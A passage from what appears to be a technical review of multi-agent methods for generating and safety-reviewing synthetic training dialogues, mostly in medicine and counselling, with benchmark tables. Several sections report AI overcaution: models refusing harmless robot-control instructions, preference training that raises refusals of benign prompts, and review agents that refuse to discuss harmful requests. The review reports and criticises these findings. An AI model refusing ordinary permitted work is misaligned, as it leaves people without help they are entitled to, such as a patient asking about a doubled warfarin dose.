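In a timing test, the full process took 342 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for an ordinary answer. Because this was so slow, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its revised answers and on the simulated scenes, after which it answered in six seconds without a simulation. The tuned model beat the original in 85.2% of comparisons when the training set contained only revised answers to harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and in 93.3% when the scenes were added.

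The main test used 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. GPT-4 compared the answers of a MATRIX-tuned 30-billion-parameter model with those of other models, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the tuned model's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% / 6% | 80% / 11% | 84% / 2% | 82% / 9% |
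| Trained on revisions guided by fixed rules | 89% / 5% | 81% / 11% | 76% / 6% | 90% / 6% |
| RLAIF (preferences labelled by a model) | 84% / 10% | 80% / 15% | 71% / 10% | 72% / 10% |
| RLCD (pairs of contrasting answers) | 66% / 21% | 62% / 18% | 44% / 41% | 50% / 33% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% / 26% | 64% / 30% | 74% / 21% | 58% / 33% |

The tuned model kept its general ability, scoring 6.99 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, the same as the original model. The margins in the table don't measure safety alone, because the judge's instructions also mentioned helpfulness, creativity and level of detail. When GPT-4 judged only harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the tuned model's win rate against RLCD fell from 66% to 46%, and it lost 16% of comparisons.

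Pang and colleagues also recruited 35 volunteers to compare anonymous answers to 100 harmful questions. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs, which gave 875 ratings for a 13-billion-parameter model and another 875 for the larger one. The volunteers preferred both tuned models to the GPT-4 of that time, which current models have long since overtaken.

The preference may also have had little to do with safety. When a user asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 refused in one sentence, while the tuned model wrote four paragraphs about the law, pollution and legal advice. Both answers are safe, so a volunteer who chose the longer one was choosing it for the explanation. Because every question was harmful, the ratings also couldn't measure over-refusal.

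### The theoretical case against fixed rules

Pang and colleagues also offer a proof that MATRIX beats criticism based on fixed rules, the approach they attribute to Constitutional AI. Let ξ be the highest chance, over all possible requests, that a fixed criticism leads to a harmless and helpful revision. The theorem states that MATRIX does at least as well on every request if

√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ))

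Here λ is a measure of how unreliable the simulation's criticisms are (not the settings λ in the earlier proof). The result rests on three assumptions:

- Using all the simulation's criticisms together works at least as well as using any single one.
- The criticisms are stable. If P is the chance of a good revision with all n criticisms, and p(i) the chance with only the i-th, then (1/n) × log(P / (p(1) × … × p(n))) ≤ λ for every n.
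- Every request has at least some minimum chance of a good final answer.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the stability assumption. In a long simulation, this assumption implies that single criticisms succeed with an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least about e^(−λ). If λ is 0.1, that minimum is 90%, and the theorem covers only fixed criticisms that succeed less than 48% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the two figures are 61% and 14%. In effect, the theorem assumes that the simulated criticisms are much better than the fixed ones.

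Because ξ is a maximum over all requests, it is close to 1 if a fixed rule almost always works on even one easy request, and the theorem then no longer applies. Pang and colleagues nonetheless consider the condition fairly easy to meet. Their proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, whereas the experiments stopped at 12. And it treats the criticism in Constitutional AI as a fixed text, although Bai and colleagues had the model write a new criticism of each answer. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for MATRIX than the theorem is.

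### Several agents behind one counsellor

MATRIX gives a role to each person an answer might affect, whereas MAGneT splits the counsellor's role among eight agents. At the start, one agent writes a plan based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps clients question unhelpful thoughts. At each turn, five agents draft a reply, each using a different technique: reflecting the client's words, asking questions, suggesting solutions, reassuring the client that the experience is normal, or explaining the psychology behind it. Another agent reads the plan and the conversation and selects the techniques that fit that turn. The last agent combines the drafts into one reply.

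Seven licensed clinical psychologists compared 50 of these sessions with 50 from Psych8k, a method with a single counsellor agent. Two of them judged each pair on nine aspects, including safety and authenticity, without knowing which method had produced which session. On average, they preferred MAGneT in 77.2% of comparisons. Their agreement was fairly good (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But MAGneT's counsellor had the intake form, while the Psych8k counsellor had only a short instruction and the conversation so far, so some of the preference may be due to the extra information instead of the extra agents.

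Mandal and colleagues ran other comparisons that separate these causes better. GPT-4o rated six counselling skills from 0 to 6 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The averages over the six skills are as follows:

| Counsellor | Mean score |
|---|---|
| One Llama model with 8 billion parameters and one long prompt | 3.27 |
| The same model as planner, technique selector and writer, without the five specialists | 3.53 |
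| The same model in all eight roles | 3.57 |
| The same, but with GPT-4o-mini selecting the techniques | 3.75 |
| One Llama model with 70 billion parameters and one long prompt | 4.51 |

Dividing the work helped the small model, but the five specialists added only 0.04 points. Planning and choosing a technique mattered more. A single large model beat the whole team, which may help explain why the clinicians in the Graph2Counsel study almost always ranked MAGneT's sessions last, since GPT-4o wrote the Graph2Counsel sessions while MAGneT relied mostly on the small Llama model. MAGneT also used 3.6 times as much output text and time as the single-agent methods.

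More agents also mean more handovers that can fail. When Mandal and colleagues replaced Llama with a Qwen model of similar size, MAGneT fell behind the simpler CACTUS method on four of the six skills, by the widest margins on focus and strategy. They attribute those two drops to how Qwen wrote the plans. Llama labelled each technique, but Qwen worked the techniques into a continuous description, which gave the technique selector less information to use.

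### Plans learned from human role-play

In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) return to the single script but give its writer a plan learned from people. They noticed that synthetic counselling sessions are short and follow a narrow pattern. Three Chinese collections average between 6 and 18 exchanges per session, compared with about 36 in a Japanese collection where trained counsellors played both parts. Synthetic clients tend to explain everything at the beginning, while those in the human role-plays start with short messages and open up later. In one synthetic collection, 67% of the counsellor's messages end with a question mark.

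Qi and Inaba selected 1,006 long sessions from the 6,589 Japanese ones, all of which the counsellors playing the clients had rated highly. Gemini models labelled each message by its function, such as open question, hesitation or self-disclosure. Two crowd workers labelled about 700 of the messages, and the Gemini labels agreed with theirs almost as well as the two workers agreed with each other.

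A Gemini model also condensed each session into a short Chinese dialogue. Qi and Inaba then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the sequence of labels in the full session from the short version. Given a new synthetic dialogue, this planner builds a sequence one label at a time and scores each candidate as

score = log-probability from the planner + guidance

The guidance term favours labels that are common at that stage of human sessions and penalises repetition. Finally, a larger model writes the full session and may depart from the plan to keep the conversation sounding natural. About 58% of the labels in the finished sessions matched the plan in the right order.

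Two model judges scored expanded versions of 600 synthetic dialogues from 0 to 5 for completeness, the counsellor's skill and the client's engagement.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original short dialogue | 2.36 |
| Expanded without a plan | 2.43 |
| Expanded with a plan made for a different dialogue | 3.41 |
| Expanded with a plan from a general model | 3.61 |
| The same, with three human plans as examples | 3.87 |
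| Expanded with a plan from the trained planner | 4.24 |

Using a plan made for a different dialogue still produced more than half of the trained planner's gain over expansion without a plan. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from following the general shape of a human session, and the rest from fitting the plan to the case. Asking for a longer dialogue helped little, and it lowered the score of the collection with the longest original dialogues from 3.24 to 2.53.

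Three psychology undergraduates preferred the planned sessions to the originals in 71% to 76% of judgements. The planned sessions won 28% of judgements and lost 46% against counselling dialogues from professional books.

Qi and Inaba then generated 10,964 sessions and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on them. In simulated counselling, two model judges gave it 4.70 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for the best of nine existing Chinese models. The runner-up was built on an older base model, so the new data may not explain the whole gap. The planner reduces the need for experts to write sessions, but it still depends on trained counsellors for the original role-plays.

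### When agents lose their roles

Even well-designed roles can break down as a conversation goes on. Persona drift occurs when a character gradually changes, as when an anxious patient who knows little about medicine becomes calm and well informed. Role confusion occurs when an agent does another role's job. For example, the patient might tell the doctor which blood test to order. Echoing is a form of role confusion in which an agent adopts its partner's language, views or goals. These faults can spoil training data even if every sentence is fluent and medically correct, because a student model may learn to respond as if patients diagnose themselves.

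Luo and Laban had people check conversations between every pairing of three models. The client had an invented persona, and the responder was told to chat like an ordinary person. The table shows the share of conversations in which at least one message echoed the partner's role.

| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
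| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

One likely cause is that chat models are trained to write the assistant's messages in reply to a user's. If the model playing the patient gets a transcript that labels the patient as the user and the doctor as the assistant, it may write the doctor's next message instead of the patient's.

The remedy, egocentric context projection, changes only these labels. A program stores each message with the name of its real speaker. Before the patient speaks, the program marks the patient's earlier messages as "self" and the doctor's as "partner", and before the doctor speaks, it does the reverse. With this change, the human annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. A model judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations, which suggests it raises many false alarms.

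The effect on persona drift was smaller. To measure drift, Luo and Laban asked the client fixed questions before the conversation and at intervals during it, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" They put the questions in separate requests so that the answers wouldn't affect the conversation. If e(0) is the embedding of the first answer and e(t) that of the answer at turn t, then

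drift = 1 − cos(e(0), e(t))

Drift is measured on a scale from 0, for the same meaning, to 2. Across three models and three questions, relabelling reduced drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, and eight of the nine reductions were statistically significant. Relabelling therefore seems to solve echoing but only part of the drift. Luo and Laban suggest that drift also comes from training that pulls every model back towards the helpful assistant role, and from small errors that grow as the agents respond to each other.

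These echoing rates may not apply to medicine, where the two roles differ more than in a casual chat. The experiments also had only two speakers. A consultation that also includes a nurse or a relative would need a separate label for each partner, which the method allows but Luo and Laban didn't test.

### Whether the roles should share a model

Using one model for every role is simple, and MATRIX does so to let the model improve without outside help. Pang and colleagues also tried using one model to write the first answer and another to run the simulation. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answer and a 30-billion-parameter model ran the simulation, GPT-4 rated the result better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer 61% of the time. With the two models swapped, the figure was 47%. A developer with only one strong model might therefore benefit more from using it to examine answers than to draft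 them.

The evidence is less clear for the speakers. Luo and Laban conclude that personas come through more consistently when both agents use the same model, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. They measured how closely conversations with the same persona resemble each other, compared with conversations from other personas, on a scale where 1 is best. Two DeepSeek agents scored 0.39, while a DeepSeek client with a GPT-4o-mini responder scored 0.68. A GPT-4o-mini client with a DeepSeek responder scored 0.10. The choice of responder seems to matter more than whether the models match. A high score isn't always good, because ten nearly identical conversations would also score high.

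### A role sheet for one consultation

A developer can write these choices down before generating anything. The sheet below is an example for the warfarin case. The safety reviewer and the reference checker work on the finished conversation, so they never speak to the patient.

| Role | Information | Task | Permitted output | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own history: warfarin, sore knee, recent black stools | Ask about ibuprofen, and mention the stools only if asked about bleeding | One to three plain sentences, no medical advice | The moderator ends the visit |
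| Doctor | The conversation and a drug guideline, but not the case notes | Find the risks, then advise | One question, or advice with a source | The moderator ends the visit |
| Moderator | The conversation and the full case notes | Choose the next speaker and catch lines that break a role | A role's name, "retry" or "end" | The stools have come up and the doctor has responded to them, or 20 turns have passed |
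| Safety reviewer | The finished conversation and written safety rules | Look for harmful advice and missing warnings | Accept, revise with a reason, or reject | It accepts or rejects the dialogue, or two revisions have failed |
| Reference checker | The doctor's factual claims and the cited sources | Compare each claim with its source | Supported, unsupported or source not found | It has checked every claim |

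The moderator's stopping rule depends on a fact the doctor has to discover, not on whether the patient is satisfied. If the doctor never asks about bleeding, the conversation runs to its limit, and the developer can discard it or use it as the worse example in a preference pair. If the doctor had the case notes from the start, this failure might never appear.

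## Reviewing the dialogues for safety

A simulated doctor can stay in role for a whole consultation and still give dangerous advice, so each dialogue needs a safety review before it enters a training set. The reviewing model needs written rules, because otherwise it relies on whatever it learned about harm in its own training. It also needs the whole dialogue. "Yes, take two paracetamol" is usually sound advice for a sore knee, but not if the patient said six lines earlier that they had just taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol.

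*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for reviewing the whole record. It tested safety models on household robot plans such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove, where each step looks safe alone. On 100 plans, half of them safe, its larger model was right 56% of the time when it judged each step separately and 67% when it read the full plan. Its smaller model was right 58% and 60% of the time, respectively. Experts had selected difficult cases, but guessing would score 50%, so a reviewer with the full record can still get many cases wrong.

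The reviewer then chooses among four decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | What the dialogue is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The advice is safe and answers the question | An example to imitate |
| Revise | A line or two is at fault, such as a missing warning | The corrected version as an example, or draft and correction as a preference pair |
| Label | The mistake is clear and worth learning from | An example of a broken rule, for training a reviewer |
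| Reject | The fault runs through the dialogue, or no safe version is apparent | Nothing |

Revising a faulty dialogue instead of dropping it helps keep dangerous cases in the data, as with failed generations. The reference checker handles invented doses and citations.

### When a safety rule conflicts with helping the patient

Suppose a patient realises they have taken today's warfarin twice, and asks whether this is dangerous and what to do about the next dose. Under a typical rule against physical harm, the model must avoid risky content about drugs. A model that applied this rule literally would tend to refuse, leaving the patient to guess. A useful answer would tell the patient to call their warfarin clinic or a poisons line now, before taking any more, and list the signs of bleeding that need an ambulance.

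The rules therefore have to specify which duty takes priority. For example, a rule might read, "Never explain how to cause an overdose, but always tell someone who may have had one how to get help." The reviewer also has to read the earlier turns, because the same question would call for a different response if the patient had mentioned wanting to die.

Outright refusals of medical questions are rare in recent models. *HealMed* (2026) tested four proprietary models on open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A response counted as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so these figures leave out evasive answers.

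Refusals were more common when models gave orders to a robot. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The more cautious versions within a model family tended to refuse more often. Across all 72 models, however, those that broke fewer safety rules did not refuse more often, so greater safety does not have to mean more needless refusals.

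### How AIDSAFE reviews an answer

Kumarage and colleagues built AIDSAFE to produce training examples that reason about written policies before answering. It reviews answers to single requests, not conversations, and the same model, Mixtral 8x22B, plays every role. The process has four steps:

1. One agent lists the user's possible intentions, both innocent and malicious.
2. Another agent receives the request, the intentions and five policies, then writes brief reasoning and a draft response.
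3. Two agents take turns correcting the reasoning and the response. They stop when one agrees with the other, or after three rounds.
4. A refiner reads the discussion, removes repetitive or misleading reasoning, and writes the final response. This cuts the reasoning from about 900 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 600.

The policies cover hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and helpfulness and respect. In the paper's appendix, the helpfulness policy has the same text as the hate policy, which may be a copying mistake. If the agents received that text, the policy's title was their only instruction to be helpful.

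In one published example, a user whose garden is full of pests and rodents asks how to make a poison to kill them. The reasoning includes concerns that homemade poison could hurt people or animals and may be illegal, and a plan to suggest safer alternatives. That is a reasonable answer, but a reviewer slightly stricter about physical harm would change it to a refusal, even though the user asked an ordinary gardening question.

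Kumarage and colleagues ran AIDSAFE on 5,000 prompts from BeaverTails, which covers 14 areas of harm. Each prompt took about 35 seconds. They added 5,000 examples based on general requests so that the student models would keep their ordinary abilities, and used 90% of the total for training. The student models were Mistral-7B, which had no earlier safety training, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had some. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

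| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to new BeaverTails prompts | 76.00 | 96.00 | 94.14 | 97.00 |
| Safe responses to 200 unsafe prompts from WildChat | 31.00 | 85.95 | 95.50 | 96.50 |
| Safe responses to jailbreaks | 51.09 | 94.04 | 72.84 | 95.39 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts not refused | 98.80 | 91.84 | 99.20 | 93.60 |
| Correct answers in five MMLU subjects | 35.42 | 34.51 | 75.78 | 60.52 |

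The jailbreak result is the most impressive because the training data contained no jailbreaks. The test applied 12 known jailbreak techniques to each of 313 harmful requests, for a total of 3,756 prompts. Mistral also improved greatly on real requests from WildChat, where Qwen had little room to improve.

Both students became more likely to refuse harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python program. Mistral's refusal rate on these rose from 1.2% to 8.2%, and Qwen's from 0.8% to 6.4%. Qwen also lost 15 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell further, to 55.73, when it was trained on the source datasets' existing responses instead, so much of the loss probably comes from this kind of fine-tuning and not from AIDSAFE's data. Mistral's score had less room to fall because it started closer to the 25% or so expected from guessing among four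 options.

In these results, "safe" means only that a classifier called ShieldGemma did not flag the response for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech or sexual content. A refusal passes easily, and an answer about warfarin that leaves out the bleeding warning might pass too.

### What the deliberation adds

Kumarage and colleagues also trained students on data from a single model prompted to reason about the policies without discussion. These students gave safe responses about as often as the AIDSAFE students but refused significantly more harmless prompts. The extra agents therefore seem to reduce unnecessary refusals more than they increase safe responses.

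The comparison doesn't isolate the deliberation, because the single model also worked without the list of intentions and the refiner. Scores for how closely the reasoning followed the policies, on a scale from 1 to 5, give a rough idea of what each step contributed:

| Stage | Score on BeaverTails prompts |
|---|---|
| Single model | 3.85 |
| AIDSAFE's first draft, with the list of intentions | 4.07 |
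| After deliberation | 4.31 |
| After the refiner | 4.27 |

About half of the gain came before the agents began to deliberate. The refiner shortened the reasoning but slightly lowered its score. The final responses scored almost the same with AIDSAFE (4.91) as with the single model (4.85).

Claude 3 Sonnet gave all these scores, and no person graded the data. Kumarage and colleagues chose model graders because people find it slow and difficult to agree on the quality of such reasoning. Human graders might still have caught some odd steps. In one published example, a user wants to insult their boss's race, and the reasoning cites the policies on physical harm and fraud to support a warning that the user could lose their job.

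Further training on preference data made over-refusal worse. Kumarage and colleagues first had ShieldGemma rank several responses from the trained Mistral, but the better and worse responses followed the policies almost equally well. Training on these pairs raised safety to 100% but cut the share of harmless prompts the model answered to as low as 51.82%. They then used another model to steer Mistral towards bad reasoning when it wrote the worse response in each pair. Training on the new pairs raised safe responses on WildChat from 85.95% to 94.22% and lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 91.84% to 80.67%. A developer who measured only safety would have chosen the first method, despite its higher rate of over-refusal.

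AIDSAFE can also fail because its agents are too cautious. If the model playing them has strong safety training, it may refuse to discuss a harmful request, which leaves no reasoning to train on.

### Review at every turn

If a long conversation is reviewed only at the end, one bad answer may already have shaped everything after it. Checking each reply before the patient or client receives it prevents this, but requires many more model calls.

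*PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to generate 1,003 Chinese counselling dialogues. After the counsellor drafts a reply, a simulated client predicts several reactions, including silence, an outpouring of emotion and an angry outburst. This client sees only the conversation, not the real client's role card. A safety agent then judges whether the draft could increase risk or cause an emotional breakdown. If so, it suggests changes, and the counsellor rewrites the reply until the agent finds no risk.

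Three psychologists, who were also co-authors of the paper, rated 50 sampled dialogues for safety on a scale from 0 to 5. A student based on Qwen3-8B scored 4.41 when separate agents repeated the check before every reply, and 4.05 when one model did all the reasoning itself. Two earlier counselling models scored 3.82 and 3.86. Because the agents were still checking replies during the test, the 4.41 doesn't measure how much the student learned from reviewed data.

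Xia and colleagues regenerated the data without the risk check and retrained the student, which is a better test of the check itself. They then used 100 simulated scenarios in which a model tracked the client's emotional state. A conversation succeeded if the emotion score rose above 100 and failed if it fell below 10.

| Result | With risk check | Without risk check |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 38 | 54 |
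| Failed conversations | 9 | 10 |
| Average final emotion score | 78.56 | 77.11 |
| Variation between scenarios (standard deviation) | 30.71 | 33.22 |

The check made outcomes slightly steadier, but fewer conversations succeeded. Some of the difference may be chance, since the full system averaged 51 successes over three runs in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of about 9. The simulation also measured whether clients felt better, not whether the advice was safe. A good counsellor may have to ask about suicide even if the question upsets the client. The project's final filter had a similar weakness, because it kept only dialogues in which the client finished without negative emotions.

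In *A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation*, Cho (2026) made the reviewer a permanent member of a team of six. Four agents provide empathy, motivation, plans or new ways of looking at a problem, and a controller chooses which of them contribute to each turn. A director combines their drafts, and a "Responsible Agent" checks the result for emotional safety and ethics before the user receives it.

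Cho ran the system on the participants' side of seven recorded interviews. GPT-4-turbo scored 50 responses and gave every role an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 for appropriateness. A separate model sorted the responses into 12 types and labelled at least one "inappropriate". The sample included drafts by individual agents, so the reviewer may not have missed any inappropriate responses. But no humans rated the responses, so it is impossible to tell which model was right. Cho didn't train a student model on the output.

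Preparing the interviews can also easily remove context the reviewer needs. Cho deleted the interviewer's questions and every reply of fewer than three words. If an interviewer had asked about suicidal thoughts and the participant had answered "yes", the reviewer would have seen neither the question nor the answer.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

To train a better reviewer, a developer needs examples of mistakes with reliable labels. Real counselling records rarely have such labels, and published training sets usually exclude bad sessions. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) got around this in *First, Do No Harm* by telling a simulated trainee counsellor which mistake to make.

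The dialogues cover 15 common violations, which were drawn from the American Psychological Association's ethical principles with the help of clinical experts, and one category of good practice. One violation is cultural insensitivity, such as telling a client from a family-centred culture to put themselves first. DeepSeek-V3 simulated each of the 16 categories six times for each of 106 client cases, producing 10,176 dialogues.

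A supervisor role was given the category of the planted violation. It then quoted the offending sentence, named the violation, and explained why it was risky and what to say instead. GPT-4o improved these explanations and checked them against a list of criteria from two psychologists. Licensed psychologists rewrote the explanations that kept failing this check. After cleaning and review, 9,915 examples remained.

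Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to act as the supervisor. They rewarded it partly for explanations that helped a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, find and name the violation:

reward for teaching = λ₁ × (rise in the weaker model's precision in finding the sentence) + λ₂ × (rise in its accuracy in naming the violation)

The table compares versions of the supervisor. The score for finding the sentence is F1, which combines missed sentences and false alarms.

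| Version of Qwen3-8B | Names the violation correctly | Finds the sentence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No special training, prompted to reason first | 50.22% | 69.52% |
| Fully trained | 88.98% | 74.24% |
| Trained without the teaching reward | 87.71% | 73.17% |
| Trained on explanations that GPT-4o hadn't refined | 54.65% | 46.84% |

The teaching reward added little, but the refinement was essential. Without the refinement, the trained model was worse at finding the offending sentence than the model with no special training. Labelled mistakes are therefore not enough if their explanations are poor.

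Planted violations may also be easier to recognise than real ones. The label records what the simulated trainee was told to do, and a model acting out "cultural insensitivity" may exaggerate it. The violations weren't obvious, since GPT-4o named only 51.18% of them correctly without training. The trained supervisor named 88.98% correctly, but that doesn't show it would catch a real trainee's subtler mistake. Six graduate students in counselling psychology reported more confidence in their skills after reading its feedback, but the study didn't test whether their counselling improved.

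### Checking the reviewer

A reviewer's mistakes, whether false alarms or missed harm, also enter the data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rejected a response if either of two safety models flagged it. A researcher then read machine translations of 100 examples per language. The rejected response was dangerous in 94 of the Spanish examples and 93 of the English ones, but in only 57 of the German ones.

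Several reviewers can reduce such errors, but the voting rule matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of safe dialogues and misses 10% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Safe dialogues wrongly flagged | Unsafe dialogues missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.1² = 1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 2.8% |

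A developer can combine the rules by revising a dialogue after one flag and rejecting it only after two.

Chen and colleagues labelled their robot plans by majority vote among three different models, then had three experts label a random 1% of the training set without seeing the models' labels. The majority label matched the experts' label for 96.0% of the sample. The majority vote had an F1 score of 95.65%, compared with 89.89% to 91.67% for the individual models.

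The sample contained only about 137 plans, so the disagreements amount to five or six. If the same rate held across all 13,692 training plans, about 550 labels would be wrong. The models also received a note about the safety precaution relevant to each task, written when the task was created. A reviewer of medical dialogues would need a similar note, for example that the case concerns bleeding, to have the same advantage.

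A reviewer's agreement with experts doesn't show that the data it approves will produce a better student model. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested this in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools. The lab generated 32,787 examples in which an agent should ignore a harmful instruction but finish the legitimate part of its task, and its safety model kept 28,705 of them. The lab then trained Qwen3.5-4B in three ways: on 50,000 ordinary examples alone, on those plus the unfiltered safety data, and on those plus the filtered safety data.

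| Measure (%) | Before training | Ordinary data only | Unfiltered safety data added | Filtered safety data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm (lower is better) | 57.49 | 45.61 | 31.91 | 20.32 |
| Successful attacks, AgentSecurityBench (lower is better) | 90.39 | 85.24 | 34.72 | 23.82 |
| Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | 77.19 | 36.06 | 38.50 | 42.53 |
| Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn | 49.44 | 25.00 | 6.11 | 6.11 |
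| Function-calling accuracy | 76.04 | 83.21 | 78.69 | 81.12 |

Filtering clearly helped, and the amount of data can't explain the gain, since the filtered set was smaller. But after training on the safety data, the share of harmless tasks completed on AgentDyn fell from 25% to about 6%, with or without the filter. Attacks on AgentDyn also rarely succeeded after this training, though an agent that completes so few tasks gives attackers few opportunities. On AgentDojo, most of the drop in harmless tasks completed came from the ordinary data.

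The filter rejected far fewer training examples than its benchmark results suggested it would. On ATBench, a test of 1,000 agent records, the 4-billion-parameter version was right 72.4% of the time and wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe records. At that rate, it would have rejected more than a third of the training examples, but it rejected only 12%. Developers therefore need to check a filter on a sample of the data it will screen.

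Even an accurate reviewer can't guarantee a safe student model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests the trained model for this, using prompts outside the subject of its training and comparing it with models trained on matched harmless data.

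## Checking facts and references

The reference checker is meant to catch factual errors that a dialogue's safety review can miss, such as a wrong dose. Rule-based programs like those in EMSDialog can confirm from the case record that the patient takes warfarin, but they can't confirm that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is risky. To check that, the reference checker needs sources from outside the case.

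### From an answer to separate claims

Suppose the simulated doctor says that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely with warfarin, that paracetamol is safer, and that the patient can take up to 4 grams of it a day. The doctor cites one article for all of this. A full check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, such as "An adult who takes warfarin can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day."
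2. Look up the cited source, or search for one if the doctor cites nothing.
3. Confirm that the source exists and that its title, authors and identifier belong to the same publication.
4. Read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.
5. Check that the source is current, for example that nobody has retracted the article or replaced the guideline.

If the checker skips the first step, it may approve the whole answer because the article supports the point about ibuprofen. The wording of each claim matters too. The usual daily limit of paracetamol for healthy adults is four grams, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a source about healthy adults doesn't support the claim about this patient.

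Models are good at splitting answers into individual claims. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 split medical answers into claims, and a doctor checked the results for 72 questions. All 330 claims GPT-4 extracted appeared in the original answers, and it missed only six others. Dialogue is probably harder to split, because a reply like "yes, that's fine" makes a medical claim only when read with the patient's question.

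### Whether the source exists

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title didn't match a paper in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct in 54.6% of its responses. When models named a real paper, they often gave the correct first author and invented the other authors.

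A low rate of invented references can also be misleading when a model often declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in only 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer in 52.1%. Of the responses that gave a reference, 21.3% invented it.

This was a hard test, because an ideal paper may not have existed for the 50 of 69 passages that had carried an invented reference in print. *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) found more encouraging results for surgical information, where five of nine AI models invented no references, though Grok 3 invented 34% of its references.

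Checking whether a cited paper exists takes little work and doesn't require a language model. Topaz and colleagues used a program to compare titles with the indexes, and people reviewed the near matches. The program also has to check that the identifier matches the title. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

### Why a real citation can fail to support a sentence

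*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reference can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, using seven citation formats. When the models had to cite PubMed numbers directly, every number led to a real article, but 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's had no support in the article's abstract. In one case, GPT-5 cited an article on laparoscopic imaging for a claim about skin emollients. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so a made-up number can easily match a real article.

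With ordinary citation styles, between 43% and 56% of the claims with real citations lacked support. These figures are approximate because the researchers' own small model, Med-V1, judged support from abstracts alone.

Other mismatches are harder to spot. A source may cover only part of a claim, as when the claim lists four recommended treatments for post-traumatic stress and the article discusses only two. It may also contradict the claim. One clinical guideline states that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cites found no lasting benefit over that period.

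Models still make unsupported claims when they can search the web. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with search in early 2024, about 30% of its statements weren't supported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

A correct claim can also lack a supporting passage. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. The models got the direction right in 78% to 98% of judgements, depending on the type of bias. But when GPT-5 checked the judgements against passages that a search program had retrieved from the trial reports, it found support for only 60% to 65% of them.

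Some claims may lack support only because the search missed the relevant passages. The checker found more support when it received five passages than when it received one. Some judgements may also depend on what a report leaves out, which no passage can state directly. When a reference checker finds no support for a claim, it should therefore label the claim "unsupported" instead of "false", and search again before rejecting it.

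### Three kinds of checker

Med-V1 compares a claim with a retrieved source. *ChemOrch* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2025) uses chemistry software and databases to work out answers. In *AQuilt* (Ke, Deng et al., 2025), the model that writes the data also inspects it. *ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian et al., 2025) divides writing, checking and repair among several models.

| Checker | What it consults | Best suited to | What it can miss |
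|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a retrieved source (Med-V1) | The title and abstract of an article | Findings from published studies | Details found only in the full text |
| Tools and executable tests (ChemOrch) | Calculations and database entries | Quantities, names and structures | Advice that no program can compute |
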